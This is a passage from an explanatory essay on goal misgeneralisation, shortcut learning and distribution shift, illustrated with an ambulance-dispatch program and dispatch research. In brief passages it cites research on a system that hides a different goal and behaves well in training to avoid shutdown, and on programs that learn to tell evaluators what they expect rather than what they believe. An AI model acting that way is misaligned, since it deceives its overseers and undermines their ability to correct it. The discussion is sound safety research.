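They found a similar pattern in a network that had to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the 162,000 training photographs, not much more than the share of distinguishing calls in the dispatch record. The network classified 94.6% of test photographs correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, its worst group.

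Another of their experiments is weaker evidence for starvation. They coloured images of digits so that colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in testing. The network's accuracy fell from 91.1% in training to 23.7% in testing. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a program that used only shape could score at most 75%. Colour was the better predictor in training, so even a learner with no preference for easy features could have improved its training accuracy by using it.

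Starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that ignoring weaker features protects a network from overfitting when training and test data share the same dominant features. In a city whose ambulances stay identical, a dispatcher that learned to consider only distance would do almost as well as one that also considered other features.

### Features that are easier to use

The two-weight dispatcher had an unrealistic advantage, because each record already showed whether the closer unit could help. A real program would have to work this out by combining the caller's complaint with each unit's crew and equipment, which is much harder than reading the distance from the record.

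*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues built examples with a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut feature, and varied the signal strength of each. When the shortcut was 85% reliable but had 64 times the core feature's signal strength, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this excess reliance was greater in deeper networks.

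In a simplified theory of a network with one hidden layer, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of signal strength and distance between the two classes. It therefore becomes more sensitive to a feature that predicts the class with 85% accuracy than to one with 90% accuracy once the first feature's signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the second's.

Image networks showed the same effect. When the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features, a network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable feature. Networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds relied too much on the background. They recognised birds on the wrong background more accurately when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed the background's colour.

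Linear models, including logistic regression, showed little of this bias. The theory predicts none for linear networks, although its proof assumes that examples of the same class vary very little. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) drops that assumption and finds that linear networks can also favour a shortcut if it dominates most of the training examples. These networks learn the features of larger groups of examples faster, and those features keep more influence after training.

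For groups whose centres lie at right angles to each other, Lim and colleagues give the final influence of a group's feature as

π*m* / (σ² + π*m*²)

where π is the group's share of the examples, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the average variance within groups. Take groups with the dispatch record's shares, 99.5% and 0.5%, and set *m* to 1. If the variance is 0.1, the common group's feature has an influence of 0.91 and the rare group's 0.05. If there were no variance, both would be 1.

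For agents trained by reward, Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the true goal in training but not later. They consider both conditions easy to meet in realistic tasks, so they expect the result to depend mostly on whether the proxy is easier to learn. It may be easier because it uses simpler features or because its reward is *denser*, meaning that it comes more often. They compare this with evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love. A dispatcher could face the same difference in reward density if it got a score for every quick arrival but a reviewer's judgement on only a few calls.

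A learner that adopts a proxy may even do better during training. Langosco and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy reward.

### Size, pretraining and longer training

Making a network larger did not remove the preference for simple features in any of these controlled experiments. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues gave a network with 2,000 hidden units one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and it used only the simple one. They also joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four widely used image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle pictures.

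Broad pretraining has worked better. D'Amour and colleagues tested BiT, a larger image model that first trained on a different image collection and then on the same photographs as ResNet-50. BiT correctly classified 55.5% of heavily pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Accuracy on these photographs also varied less between copies of BiT than between copies of ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points rather than 2.4, but on photographs with reduced contrast it varied more, at 1.9 points rather than 0.8. Because BiT differed in both size and training data, the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. All the BiT copies started from the same pretrained model, so their differences came only from the final stage of training.

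With the language model BERT, the researchers also varied the first stage of training. They pretrained it five times with different seeds and tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences were. To look for a gender shortcut, they compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the gap in ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although all were about equally accurate. Both the pretraining seed and the tuning seed affected the correlation.

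Hermann and colleagues found that pretrained image models were also sensitive to how available the background was. These experiments show that pretraining can leave shortcuts in place, but they used models much smaller than today's (the BERT version had 340 million parameters). We can therefore infer little from them about how often the largest current models take shortcuts.

Whether longer training helps depends on why the learner hasn't adopted the better rule. It helped the two-weight dispatcher because errors on the 50 calls kept changing the weights until the program got those calls right. It did not help the network that could separate its points by horizontal position alone, because that network had hardly any errors left to learn from. In the linear networks that Lim and colleagues studied, the common feature dominates even in the best possible fit to the training distribution, so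 further training cannot remove its advantage. That result assumes a squared-error loss, but their experiments with other networks, including an image classifier, showed similar patterns.

### How general is the bias?

The BERT models relied on gender to different degrees, which suggests that simplicity alone does not decide which rule a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a network's design does not force it to learn a shortcut. The clearest cases of extreme simplicity bias come from data that researchers built for the purpose. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this reliance on purpose-built data to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They propose a definition and establish the bias under it, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

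Researchers also use "easy feature" to mean different things. An easy feature may need fewer cuts, appear in more examples or give a stronger signal, but these properties don't always occur together. For example, a feature could appear in every record and still take many steps to work out. In the dispatch record, closeness has all three advantages, so if a program learned the closest-idle rule, researchers could not tell from that alone which advantage was responsible.

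## What changes at deployment, and how much it costs

A program that has learned the closest-idle rule does the city almost no harm while the calls and the fleet stay the same. Once they change, the harm depends on what changed, how often the change leads to a wrong choice, and how bad each wrong choice is. In the running example, new vehicles arrived, but a city can change in other ways, and some of them would also make a program that had learned the right rule fail.

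### Four kinds of change

*Rare cases become common.* Suppose the fleet stays the same, but a psychiatric hospital closes and its former patients call for help more often. Such calls rise from 50 in 10,000 to 3,000 in 10,000. The program handles each one as it did before, so only the number of bad results grows.

*Known features occur in new combinations.* Suppose the city's only cardiac crew used to wait beside a retirement district, the source of nearly all serious heart cases, so the closest unit was usually the right one to send. If the city moves that crew across town, the callers and vehicles are still familiar, but the distances between them occur in combinations that never appeared in training.

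*New options appear.* No training record contains a crisis team. The program still runs smoothly when one is added, because the closest-idle rule can use a crisis team's position like any other unit's. A program that had learned to consider ability might do worse at first. If it had learned which named types of unit suit which complaints, it would have no data on what the new type can do.

*The link between features and outcomes changes.* Suppose every ambulance carries an antidote that works on most overdoses, and then a drug that resists it spreads. The call descriptions and the vehicles' equipment stay the same, but now only an advanced medical unit can help. Even a program that had learned "send the closest unit able to help" would fail on these calls, because it would still count ordinary ambulances as able to help. A lower score after this kind of change therefore doesn't show that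 a program learned a proxy.

Langosco and colleagues note that training data may never have represented real conditions, that conditions may drift over time, and that people may alter the inputs on purpose, as callers might if they learned that the words "chest pain" bring a faster response. A system's own actions can also change the conditions it faces. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated worlds, an agent kept collecting shields against monsters after it had destroyed them all.

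Designers cannot easily prepare for all these changes, because training data always contain conditions that never vary. Shah and colleagues call these *fixed features* and give the absence of a major world war as one example. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, even if it can predict that she would prefer a video call. For the dispatcher, the near-identical crews were a fixed feature, and nobody had a reason to list them as an assumption.

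### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify shifts by what stays the same. Let *x* be the input (in this case, the full record of a call) and *y* the correct answer (the kind of unit the city should send).

- In a *covariate shift*, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input does not. In symbols, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays the same.
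- In a *label shift*, the frequency of different answers changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look as they did before. P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) stays the same.
- In a *concept shift*, the correct answer for the same input changes, so P(*y* | *x*) is different.

| Change | Dispatch instance | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases become common | More psychiatric calls, same fleet | Covariate shift, and also label shift if the new calls resemble the old ones |
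| New combinations | The cardiac crew moves across town | Covariate shift |
| New options | Crisis teams join the fleet | Covariate shift, with an answer that did not exist in training |
| The link changes | The antidote stops working | Concept shift |

Whether a change is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on what the record contains. If the city's records left out crew and equipment, the new vehicles would cause a concept shift, because calls with the same location and distances would now need a different unit. Alice's assistant faces a covariate shift if it can tell that there is a pandemic, and a concept shift if it can't. Goal misgeneralisation is easiest to recognise under covariate shift, because the correct answer for every input has stayed the same. A better rule would have kept working, so the failure comes from the rule the system learned.

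*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes all of these changes in the same way. It represents the environment as a diagram of causes and effects, and a shift as an intervention that gives one or more variables a new distribution. Its example is a program that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Moving to a hotter country changes the distribution of temperatures, raising the average from 10°C to 20°C. If the wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind", its reading no longer depends on the wind. An ideal program with information about the fault would ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements, whereas one that had learned to repeat the gauge's reading would report no wind even in a storm.

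### What a small training error allows

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how much performance a system can lose by following a proxy when distinguishing cases become more frequent. They use the word *level*, as in a video game, for each complete situation a system can face. One level might be a maze with a particular arrangement of walls, starting point and cheese. In the dispatch example, a level is one call together with the position, crew and equipment of every free unit.

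Two reward functions score what the system does in a level. The true reward, *R*, is 1 if the system sends the right unit and 0 otherwise. The proxy reward, *R̃*, is 1 if it sends the closest unit and 0 otherwise. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy reward is also best for the true reward. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy reward falls short of the best possible true reward by more than *C*. On a psychiatric call where the crisis team is not the closest unit, sending the closest unit earns a true reward of 0, while sending the crisis team would earn 1. The shortfall is 1, so the call is C-distinguishing for any *C* below 1.

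The words "at least one" cover ties. If the right unit and a wrong one are equally close, a program that chooses only by closeness may send the right one by luck, but the call still counts as distinguishing. The two goals also play different roles in the definition. Suppose two units are equally able to help and reviewers would accept either. Sending the farther one serves the true goal but not the proxy, yet the call is non-distinguishing because a program that follows the proxy always sends an acceptable unit. Training on such calls therefore doesn't steer the program away from the proxy.

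A level can fall between the two categories. If reviewers gave a score of 0.8 to a crew that could help but was not the best choice, sending that crew would lower the score by 0.2. With *C* at 0.9, the call would be neither distinguishing nor non-distinguishing. The theorem below leaves out such levels, although a real city would have many.

Three numbers then describe the shift:

- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
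- β is the larger share of distinguishing levels in deployment.
- *C* is the loss that the proxy can cause in each of them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. The dispatch example is milder, with α = 0.005 and β = 0.3.

Real training stops before it finds a perfect policy, so they assume only that it returns some policy whose average true reward is within a tolerance, ε, of the best possible. Their Theorem 1 covers rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, training could return a policy that is the best possible for the proxy in deployment but falls short of the best true result there by more than β*C*.

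Consider a policy that always follows the proxy and, in distinguishing levels, does so in the harmful way. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. In training it loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than *C* in a share β of levels, so its average loss is more than β*C*.

For the dispatcher, the best average reward on the old calls is 1 and the closest-idle rule earns 0.995, so any tolerance of at least 0.005 admits the rule. After the new vehicles arrive, the rule earns 0.70, while the best policy earns 1. This shortfall of 0.30 exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and choosing a *C* closer to 1 would bring the bound arbitrarily close to 0.30.

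Training to a stricter tolerance is enough if the distinguishing calls in deployment are of the same kinds as the 50 in training, in the same proportions. Each kind then becomes 60 times as common (0.30 divided by 0.005), so no policy's shortfall can grow more than 60-fold. A program that got at most 10 of the 10,000 training calls wrong would have a deployment shortfall of at most 0.06.

The new vehicles bring distinguishing calls unlike any in the record. A program that has memorised the 50 exceptions has zero training error, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it, but it could do the same harm. The formal setting allows a policy to act differently in every level, so good results in the training levels imply nothing about other levels.

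Theorem 1 shows only that a bad outcome is possible. The policies within 0.005 of the best also include "send the closest unit able to help" and a program that makes 50 arbitrary mistakes on ordinary calls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit over others. The previous section's experiments on simple and easily available features are evidence about that tendency, but they do not provide a probability to use in the theorem. Shah and colleagues' account also does not predict which goal a system will learn. They built many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs. They suggest varying many fixed features and counting how many cause misgeneralisation.

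The guarantee also depends on the training objective. Theorem 1 applies to training to maximise average reward, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training to minimise worst-case regret, if it succeeds, rules out such policies.

### When no training case tells the goals apart

Theorem 1 relies on imperfect training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* includes a result that holds even for perfect training, if the training data contain no distinguishing cases.

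The paper describes an agent as a mapping from each possible shift in the environment to a policy. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy is the best possible on each of them. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if both goals have the same best policies on every training distribution. Two goals *diverge substantially* if, on some other distribution, every policy that is best for one goal is very poor for the other.

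The lemma concerns a training method that might return any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges substantially from it, the method may return an agent that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly under all conditions. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also perfect for the intended goal, so the method might return it. On a distribution where the goals diverge, the agent does very badly by the standard of the intended goal.

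The closest-idle rule got 50 training calls wrong, so the city's full record distinguishes closeness from suitability. It would not if someone had deleted those 50 calls as outliers, or if the old units had been truly identical. Keeping the calls rules out plain closeness as the goal, but not every wrong goal. A system that aims to send the closest idle unit, except in the 50 cases it memorised, makes the same choices as one with the true goal on all 10,000 calls and very different choices once the fleet changes.

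Langosco and colleagues compare the problem with *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers a reward from observed behaviour. They draw on a distinction by Amin and Singh (2016) between two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. The first is harmless because it never affects a decision. For example, an observer can never tell from behaviour whether a dispatcher counts delays in minutes or seconds, but the dispatcher would make the same decisions in any city. The second is harmful because the possible rewards agree in every situation the learner has met but disagree somewhere else.

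The paper applies the lemma to honesty. As in its code-labelling example, a program may learn to give its evaluators' answers instead of the answers it believes. If the evaluators would make mistakes anywhere outside training, feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest program, even if all the feedback is correct. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that a program can predict, then under the paper's assumptions every robustly capable program imitates the evaluators. Random mistakes do less harm, because a program that can't predict them may still do best by giving its own best guess. Reviewers who sometimes mark the wrong unit because they are tired would therefore mislead the dispatcher less than reviewers who always underrate falls.

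Shah and colleagues describe an extreme version involving two systems. One does what its designers intend. The other has a different goal but behaves well throughout training because it knows that its designers may shut it down if it misbehaves. Both receive the same scores, so scoring their behaviour in training cannot distinguish them.

The lemma proves this impossibility only for training methods that are *indifferent* between robustly capable agents. The paper calls a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might return either. Real training is biased towards some rules over others that fit the data equally well, and that bias could favour the intended goal. But developers can't count on it unless they understand the bias or have evidence beyond behaviour, such as a look at the system's internal workings. The proof also assumes agents that act perfectly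 under every shift, which no existing system does.

### Does a classifier have a goal?

Researchers disagree about which failures these results describe, because they define goal misgeneralisation differently. Langosco and colleagues base their definition on a method by Orseau and colleagues (2018) for judging whether behaviour looks goal-directed. They compare two explanations of a *trajectory*, τ, which is a record of what a system did. Under the *device* explanation, the system follows some fixed policy *d*, which may have no purpose. Under the *agent* explanation, it pursues some reward *R*. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, η:

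p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over possible policies

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward after the shift and p_agent is on average larger than p_device for the trajectories it produces. The same calculation then shows which reward the policy is most plausibly pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues tested the method in a small grid where the possible goals were the squares a system could reach. One policy kept going to where the goal had been in training, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another had memorised a single path and got stuck when it started elsewhere, and the method gave it a probability of 0.07. The method separated the two failures as intended, but the researchers acknowledge that sensible prior weights are hard to choose for realistic goals and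 that the sums quickly become too large to compute.

Whether the dispatcher counts as an agent depends on the weights assigned to possible goals and policies. Suppose it handles ten calls with two free units each and always sends the closer unit, including on some calls where the other is more suitable. Suppose also that the agent explanation gives equal weight to two goals, closeness and suitability, and assumes the dispatcher pursues its goal perfectly. The ten choices then have a probability of 1/2 under that explanation. If the device explanation treats all possible lists of ten choices as equally likely, their probability under it is 1/1,024, so the dispatcher counts as an agent. But someone who thinks "pick the smallest number in the distance column" is an obvious thing for a device to do might give that policy a weight of 0.6. The choices would then be more probable under the device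 explanation, and the same program would count as a device.

Shah and colleagues avoid the comparison by looking only at which tasks a system does well. They draw on the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with aims. They also require that the system still be capable of the intended task, which Langosco and colleagues do not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has the strictest definition of the three, and each definition gives a different result for the closest-idle dispatcher.

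| Definition | Main requirements | Closest-idle dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Low reward after the shift, and behaviour better explained by a goal than by a fixed policy | Depends on the prior weights |
| Shah and colleagues | Able to do the intended task, but behaves consistently with another goal instead | Counts, if quick tuning would correct it |
| *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | Perfect in training, then perfect for another goal and very poor for the intended one | Does not count, because it got 50 training calls wrong |

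The argument for saying that a one-step classifier has a goal is that this helps predict its behaviour without any claim about what is inside the system. "It acts to minimise distance" predicts all 3,000 of the dispatcher's mistakes. The causes are also the same as in a game-playing agent, because in both cases several rules fitted the training data and the system learned the wrong one. On this view, a separate name for classifiers would hide the fact that both have the same problem.

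One difficulty is that almost anything can count as a task. Every classifier is perfect at the task of giving the answers it gives. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a non-trivial task, but they do not define "non-trivial". A system's behaviour can also be consistent with several goals, as the dispatcher's would be with both short drives and low fuel use.

Langosco and colleagues give the main argument for the other side. In an agent that acts over many steps, capability roughly means understanding how the environment responds to actions, and the goal corresponds to the reward. Researchers can move the reward without changing the environment's rules and see whether the agent can still navigate. A classifier gives only one answer, so there is no later behavior to show whether an error came from poor skill or a wrong aim. Langosco and colleagues cite a dispute about *adversarial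 examples*, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Some researchers regard the resulting errors as defects, while others think the classifier has correctly used real but fragile patterns.

A much stricter view would require the system to represent an objective internally and search for actions that achieve it, which Hubinger and colleagues (2019) named *mesa-optimisation*. Shah and colleagues don't require this, and they treat mesa-optimisation as a type of goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues also don't require it, but they treat the two as distinct because a system can have either without the other.

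Behavioural tests may not settle such questions even for agents. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a definition of intention that does not require knowing an agent's goals, and applies it to the agent that ran past the coin. If the coin is directly in front of the agent, it no longer travels to the end of the level, so by this definition it intended to get the coin. But reaching the coin ends the game, so an agent that only ever ran to the right might also stop there.

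The amount of direct evidence for goal misgeneralisation depends on whether a classifier's failure can count as an example of it or only as shortcut learning. Most experiments on simplicity bias and gradient starvation used classifiers. If classifiers count, those experiments are direct evidence of the problem and of how easily it arises. Otherwise, the direct evidence comes mainly from agents in simulated worlds, and the classifier results support it only by analogy.

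### Low compared with what?

All the formal results above measure how far a system falls short of the best possible outcome. That is the right comparison for judging whether a better rule was available, but it cannot show whether the system did harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues for two other reference points. The *baseline value*, V₀, is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system, and only performance below it is harmful. The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. It is usually far lower than the baseline, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit them.

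Performance *V* is *η-catastrophic*, for an η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V₀

η is the fraction of the drop from the baseline value to the orthogonal value that the system has caused. In the paper's grid example, people prefer to be near one square and far from another, and past effort has already brought them close to the good one. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from this favourable starting point and the rest from further improvements people would make on their own. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that lowered the value to 3.9 would have removed half of the baseline value, and its performance would be 0.5-catastrophic.

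Marklund and colleagues chose the orthogonal value rather than the worst possible outcome because only a system that understood what people want and worked against it would reach the worst outcome. They are concerned with systems that do damage while pursuing something else. Goal misgeneralisation is that kind of failure, since nothing in the dispatcher's training would lead it to seek out the worst unit for each caller.

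Suppose the city's human dispatchers would send the right unit in 60% of calls after the new vehicles arrive. The program's 70% is then an improvement, even though its average regret is 0.30. If the dispatchers would have managed 80%, the program does harm. Let the orthogonal value be 10%, roughly what the city would get by choosing at random among ten free units of which one is right. The program has lost 10 of the 70 points between 80% and 10%, so its performance is 0.14-catastrophic. Even this overstates the damage. The program can cause deaths by sending the wrong crew, but it leaves the city's ambulances, hospitals and roads in place, and a course of events unrelated to what people want would probably contain none of them.

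## Emergency dispatch

In the running example, the closest-idle rule fails because the new units differ in what they can do. In real ambulance services, the rule can also fail when every unit is identical, because each dispatch leaves one fewer unit for the next caller, and the closest unit is sometimes the one the city can least spare.

### The cost to the next caller

Suppose a call comes from a place 4 minutes from unit 1, which covers a busy zone, and 5 minutes from unit 2, which covers a quiet one. One more call follows while the dispatched unit is still out, and it has a 0.8 chance of coming from the busy zone. The remaining unit needs 3 minutes to reach a caller in its own zone and 10 minutes to reach one in the other.

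| Unit sent first | First call | Second call, on average | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (closest) | 4 min | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 min | 12.6 min |
| Unit 2 | 5 min | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 min | 9.4 min |

Sending the closest unit saves the first caller 1 minute and costs the second an average of 4.2 minutes.

The better choice depends on demand. Sending the closest unit gives the lower total if the chance that the second call comes from the busy zone is below 57%, or if the chance of any second call before the first unit is free again is below 24%. A program trained in a quiet town could therefore learn the closest-idle rule from records in which it was the best rule, then start choosing the wrong unit as the town grew, even if the vehicles and the kinds of callers stayed the same.

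Reviewers who score each call separately would miss this fault, which appears only when the two response times are added together. Unit 1 gives the first caller the fastest response available, and the second caller's 10-minute wait looks like bad luck because unit 2 was the only one free.

In *Allocation of Emergency Units*, Chaiken (1971) proved that always sending the closest available ambulance, fire engine or police car does not necessarily minimise average travel time. In *Response Areas for Two Emergency Units*, Carter, Chaiken and Ignall (1972) modelled two units that share a region, with a boundary dividing it into a response area for each. For any boundary, the model gives the average response time and each unit's workload, so a planner can find the boundary with the shortest average response time. Some boundaries are worse than others for both response time and workload.

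A textbook version of their model, *Nonhomogeneous Rectangular City Example*, suggests that the gain can be tiny. The city is 2 miles long, and half of all calls come from a strip at its eastern end, just beyond unit 1. Unit 2 waits a mile west of unit 1. The best boundary between their areas is about 0.08 miles closer to unit 1 than the midpoint. Between the midpoint and that boundary, unit 2 should go even though unit 1 is slightly closer, because unit 1 may soon be needed in the busy strip. Only about 2% of calls come from this band, and moving the boundary from the midpoint shortens average east–west travel by 0.173%. The move also reduces the gap between the two units' workloads by 16%, and planners have mostly used the method to balance workloads.

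Larger gains are possible with a different target. Many ambulance services count *late arrivals*, those that take longer than a set time. *Dynamic ambulance dispatching* (Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2016) compares the closest-idle rule with its own rule in a simulation of a large Dutch region. The new rule cut the share of late arrivals by 18% but raised the average response time by 37%, so the paper does not claim that services should prefer it.

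A deadline makes such a result possible because all arrivals before it count the same, whether they take 4 minutes or 11. Suppose the deadline is 12 minutes and there are ten calls. Under one rule, nine callers wait 5 minutes and the tenth waits 14, so the average wait is 5.9 minutes and one arrival is late. Under another, all ten wait 8 minutes, so no arrival is late but the average wait is 36% longer. Which rule is better depends on whether saving the tenth caller 6 minutes matters more than saving each of the others 3 minutes, and neither the average wait nor the number of late arrivals measures that.

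*Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services* (Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei, 2016) estimates how much dispatching could improve on the usual rule of sending the closest idle ambulance. It proposes a rule that chooses an ambulance so that the remaining idle ones cover the region well, and compares both rules with the decisions a dispatcher would make knowing every future call. In a simplified simulation of a Dutch region, about 3.5% of arrivals were late under the closest-idle rule, 2.6% under the coverage rule and 1.5% with perfect foresight. The coverage rule therefore closed almost half of the gap between the closest-idle rule and perfect foresight, which no real dispatcher has. The simulation assumed that travel times were known and that every call kept an ambulance busy for the same length of time after it arrived.

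Mayorga, McLay and Bandara (2012) looked for the dispatch policy that maximized patients' chance of survival, rather than one that minimized response time, taking into account how urgent each call was. In their computed examples, the closest vehicle was not always the best one to send, and considering urgency raised the average probability of survival. Unlike a rule based only on distance, a policy that considers urgency can keep a nearby unit in reserve during a minor call.

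### Why services keep the rule

The closest-idle rule is simple to apply because a dispatcher needs only the units' positions and estimated travel times. Callers can understand it, and anyone can check afterwards whether the service followed it. A coverage rule, by contrast, depends on a forecast. If a patient waits an extra minute because the service expected another emergency across town that never came, the decision may be hard to defend even if the forecast was sound.

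The rule is also often close to the best available when the target is average response time. In the textbook city, it was less than a fifth of a per cent slower. Jagtenberg and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which smarter dispatching cut the average only from 4.05 to 4.01 minutes. That study already moved idle ambulances to better waiting places, which may have left little for dispatching to improve.

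Some services would improve just by sending the closest unit. In *Why the Closest Ambulance Cannot be Dispatched in an Urban Emergency*, Dean (2008) studied a city fire department whose software could not locate ambulances once they had left their stations. Dispatchers had to guess which was closest, and the department could not track how often they guessed right. Dean concluded that sending the closest ambulance would be the most important improvement, ahead of changes to staffing and to where ambulances waited.

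Even with good tracking, dispatchers can only estimate which ambulance is closest, because traffic changes. In *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026) worked with Hong Kong's fire service on cardiac arrests, for which a wrong estimate can be fatal. Their program learns travel times from records of past trips. It sends a second ambulance only if an optimistic estimate of the gap between the two routes exceeds a threshold. In tests on historical records and in simulation, it gave a better trade-off between speed and ambulance use than rules based on fixed regions or on Google's travel times. It did better because it treated travel times as uncertain while still aiming for speed.

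These arguments support the rule in a fleet of similar vehicles with spare capacity.

### Training on perfect hindsight

The perfect-foresight benchmark can also be used for training. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, trained a program to choose which ambulance to send and where it should wait afterwards. The program learns to copy what dispatchers should have done had they known every call in advance, rather than what they did.

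The method starts with a past day's calls. An optimisation program takes all of them at once, with their times, places and durations, and finds the decisions that minimise the average response time. The researchers then split this solution into examples, each of which pairs the situation when a decision was needed with the decision in the solution.

The program first uses a linear model or a small neural network to score each possible pairing of an ambulance with a call or a waiting place, based on features such as distance, the number of idle vehicles nearby and the number of recent calls in the area. It then chooses the combination of pairings with the highest total score. Training adjusts the scores so that the chosen combination matches the ideal one as often as possible. A small change in the scores usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the researchers add random noise to the scores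 during training. This makes it possible to measure whether a small change helps, which gradient descent requires.

Training a program to imitate the choices that were best in hindsight has a weakness, which the two-unit example shows. The best first choice is unit 2 if the second call comes from the busy zone and unit 1 if it comes from the quiet zone. The situation looks identical in both cases when the first call arrives, so the training examples contradict each other, and the program will tend to follow the more common answer. That answer can be wrong because the examples record which choice was better but not by how much. With a busy-zone probability of 0.8, the more common answer is unit 2, which is correct. With a probability of 0.55, it is still unit 2, but unit 1 now has the lower expected total, at 10.85 minutes compared with 11.15.

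Rautenstrauß and Schiffer focus on a different weakness. The ideal solution contains only situations that arise when every earlier decision was perfect. The trained program will make mistakes, and each one can put ambulances in places where the ideal solution never had them. The program then has to act in situations it has never seen, makes more mistakes, and drifts farther from the ideal solution. The program causes this distribution shift itself, without any change in the callers or the fleet.

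A standard remedy is DAGGER (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. The program makes some of the decisions in a simulation, an expert supplies the right decision for every resulting situation, and the program trains again on the enlarged dataset. Repeating this brings the training situations closer to the ones the program creates. Here the expert is the optimisation program, which must solve a new problem for each situation, so the method is slow.

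Rautenstrauß and Schiffer instead generate the imperfect situations in advance. They pick a random moment in the day and let an imperfect policy control the ambulances until then. The optimisation program then takes over, and they record its first decision. Of 250 training examples, 80 came from these situations and 170 from situations reached through perfect decisions.

They trained the programs on a week of San Francisco emergency calls from October 2023, tuned them on the next week and tested them on the following two weeks. For comparison, they used two policies that always sent the closest idle ambulance. After each call, one returned the ambulance to its fixed home station and the other sent it to the nearest station. The table shows how much the neural network reduced average response time between midnight and 6 a.m.

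| Ambulances | Method for adding imperfect situations | Compared with fixed stations | Compared with nearest station | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | In advance | 13.0% | 8.0% | 21 hours |
| 25 | DAGGER | 13.9% | 8.9% | 171 hours |
| 50 | In advance | 11.5% | 14.8% | 30 hours |
| 50 | DAGGER | 14.2% | 17.5% | 230 hours |

The in-advance method took about an eighth of DAGGER's computing time. It performed nearly as well as DAGGER with 25 ambulances, but the gap was wider with 50. On busy afternoons with 25 ambulances, its gains shrank to 7.3% and 2.5%.

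Adding imperfect situations to the training data did not always help. With 50 ambulances, the number the city had, programs trained only on perfect play generally did better. The largest improvements were 19% over the fixed-station policy and 28% over the nearest-station policy. A linear model trained on the mixed set did worse than both policies. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer explain that a bad decision does less harm when plenty of ambulances remain, so training in how to recover from one helps less.

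The results do not show how much San Francisco would gain by giving up the closest-idle rule alone, because the trained programs also set where ambulances waited. The researchers attribute the improvement to this placement, which put ambulances where calls were likely, including the quieter west and south of the city, and so shortened later trips. Testing every policy with the same waiting places would isolate the effect of dispatching.

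The study also provides little evidence about proxies that fail when a city changes, because the test fortnight came soon after the training week, in the same city and with the same kind of ambulance. It did compare broader with narrower training data. At weekends, programs trained on all seven days beat programs trained only on weekends by up to 9.45 percentage points, even though weekend calls are distributed differently over the city. The researchers suggest that the weekend programs overfitted a narrow set of examples.

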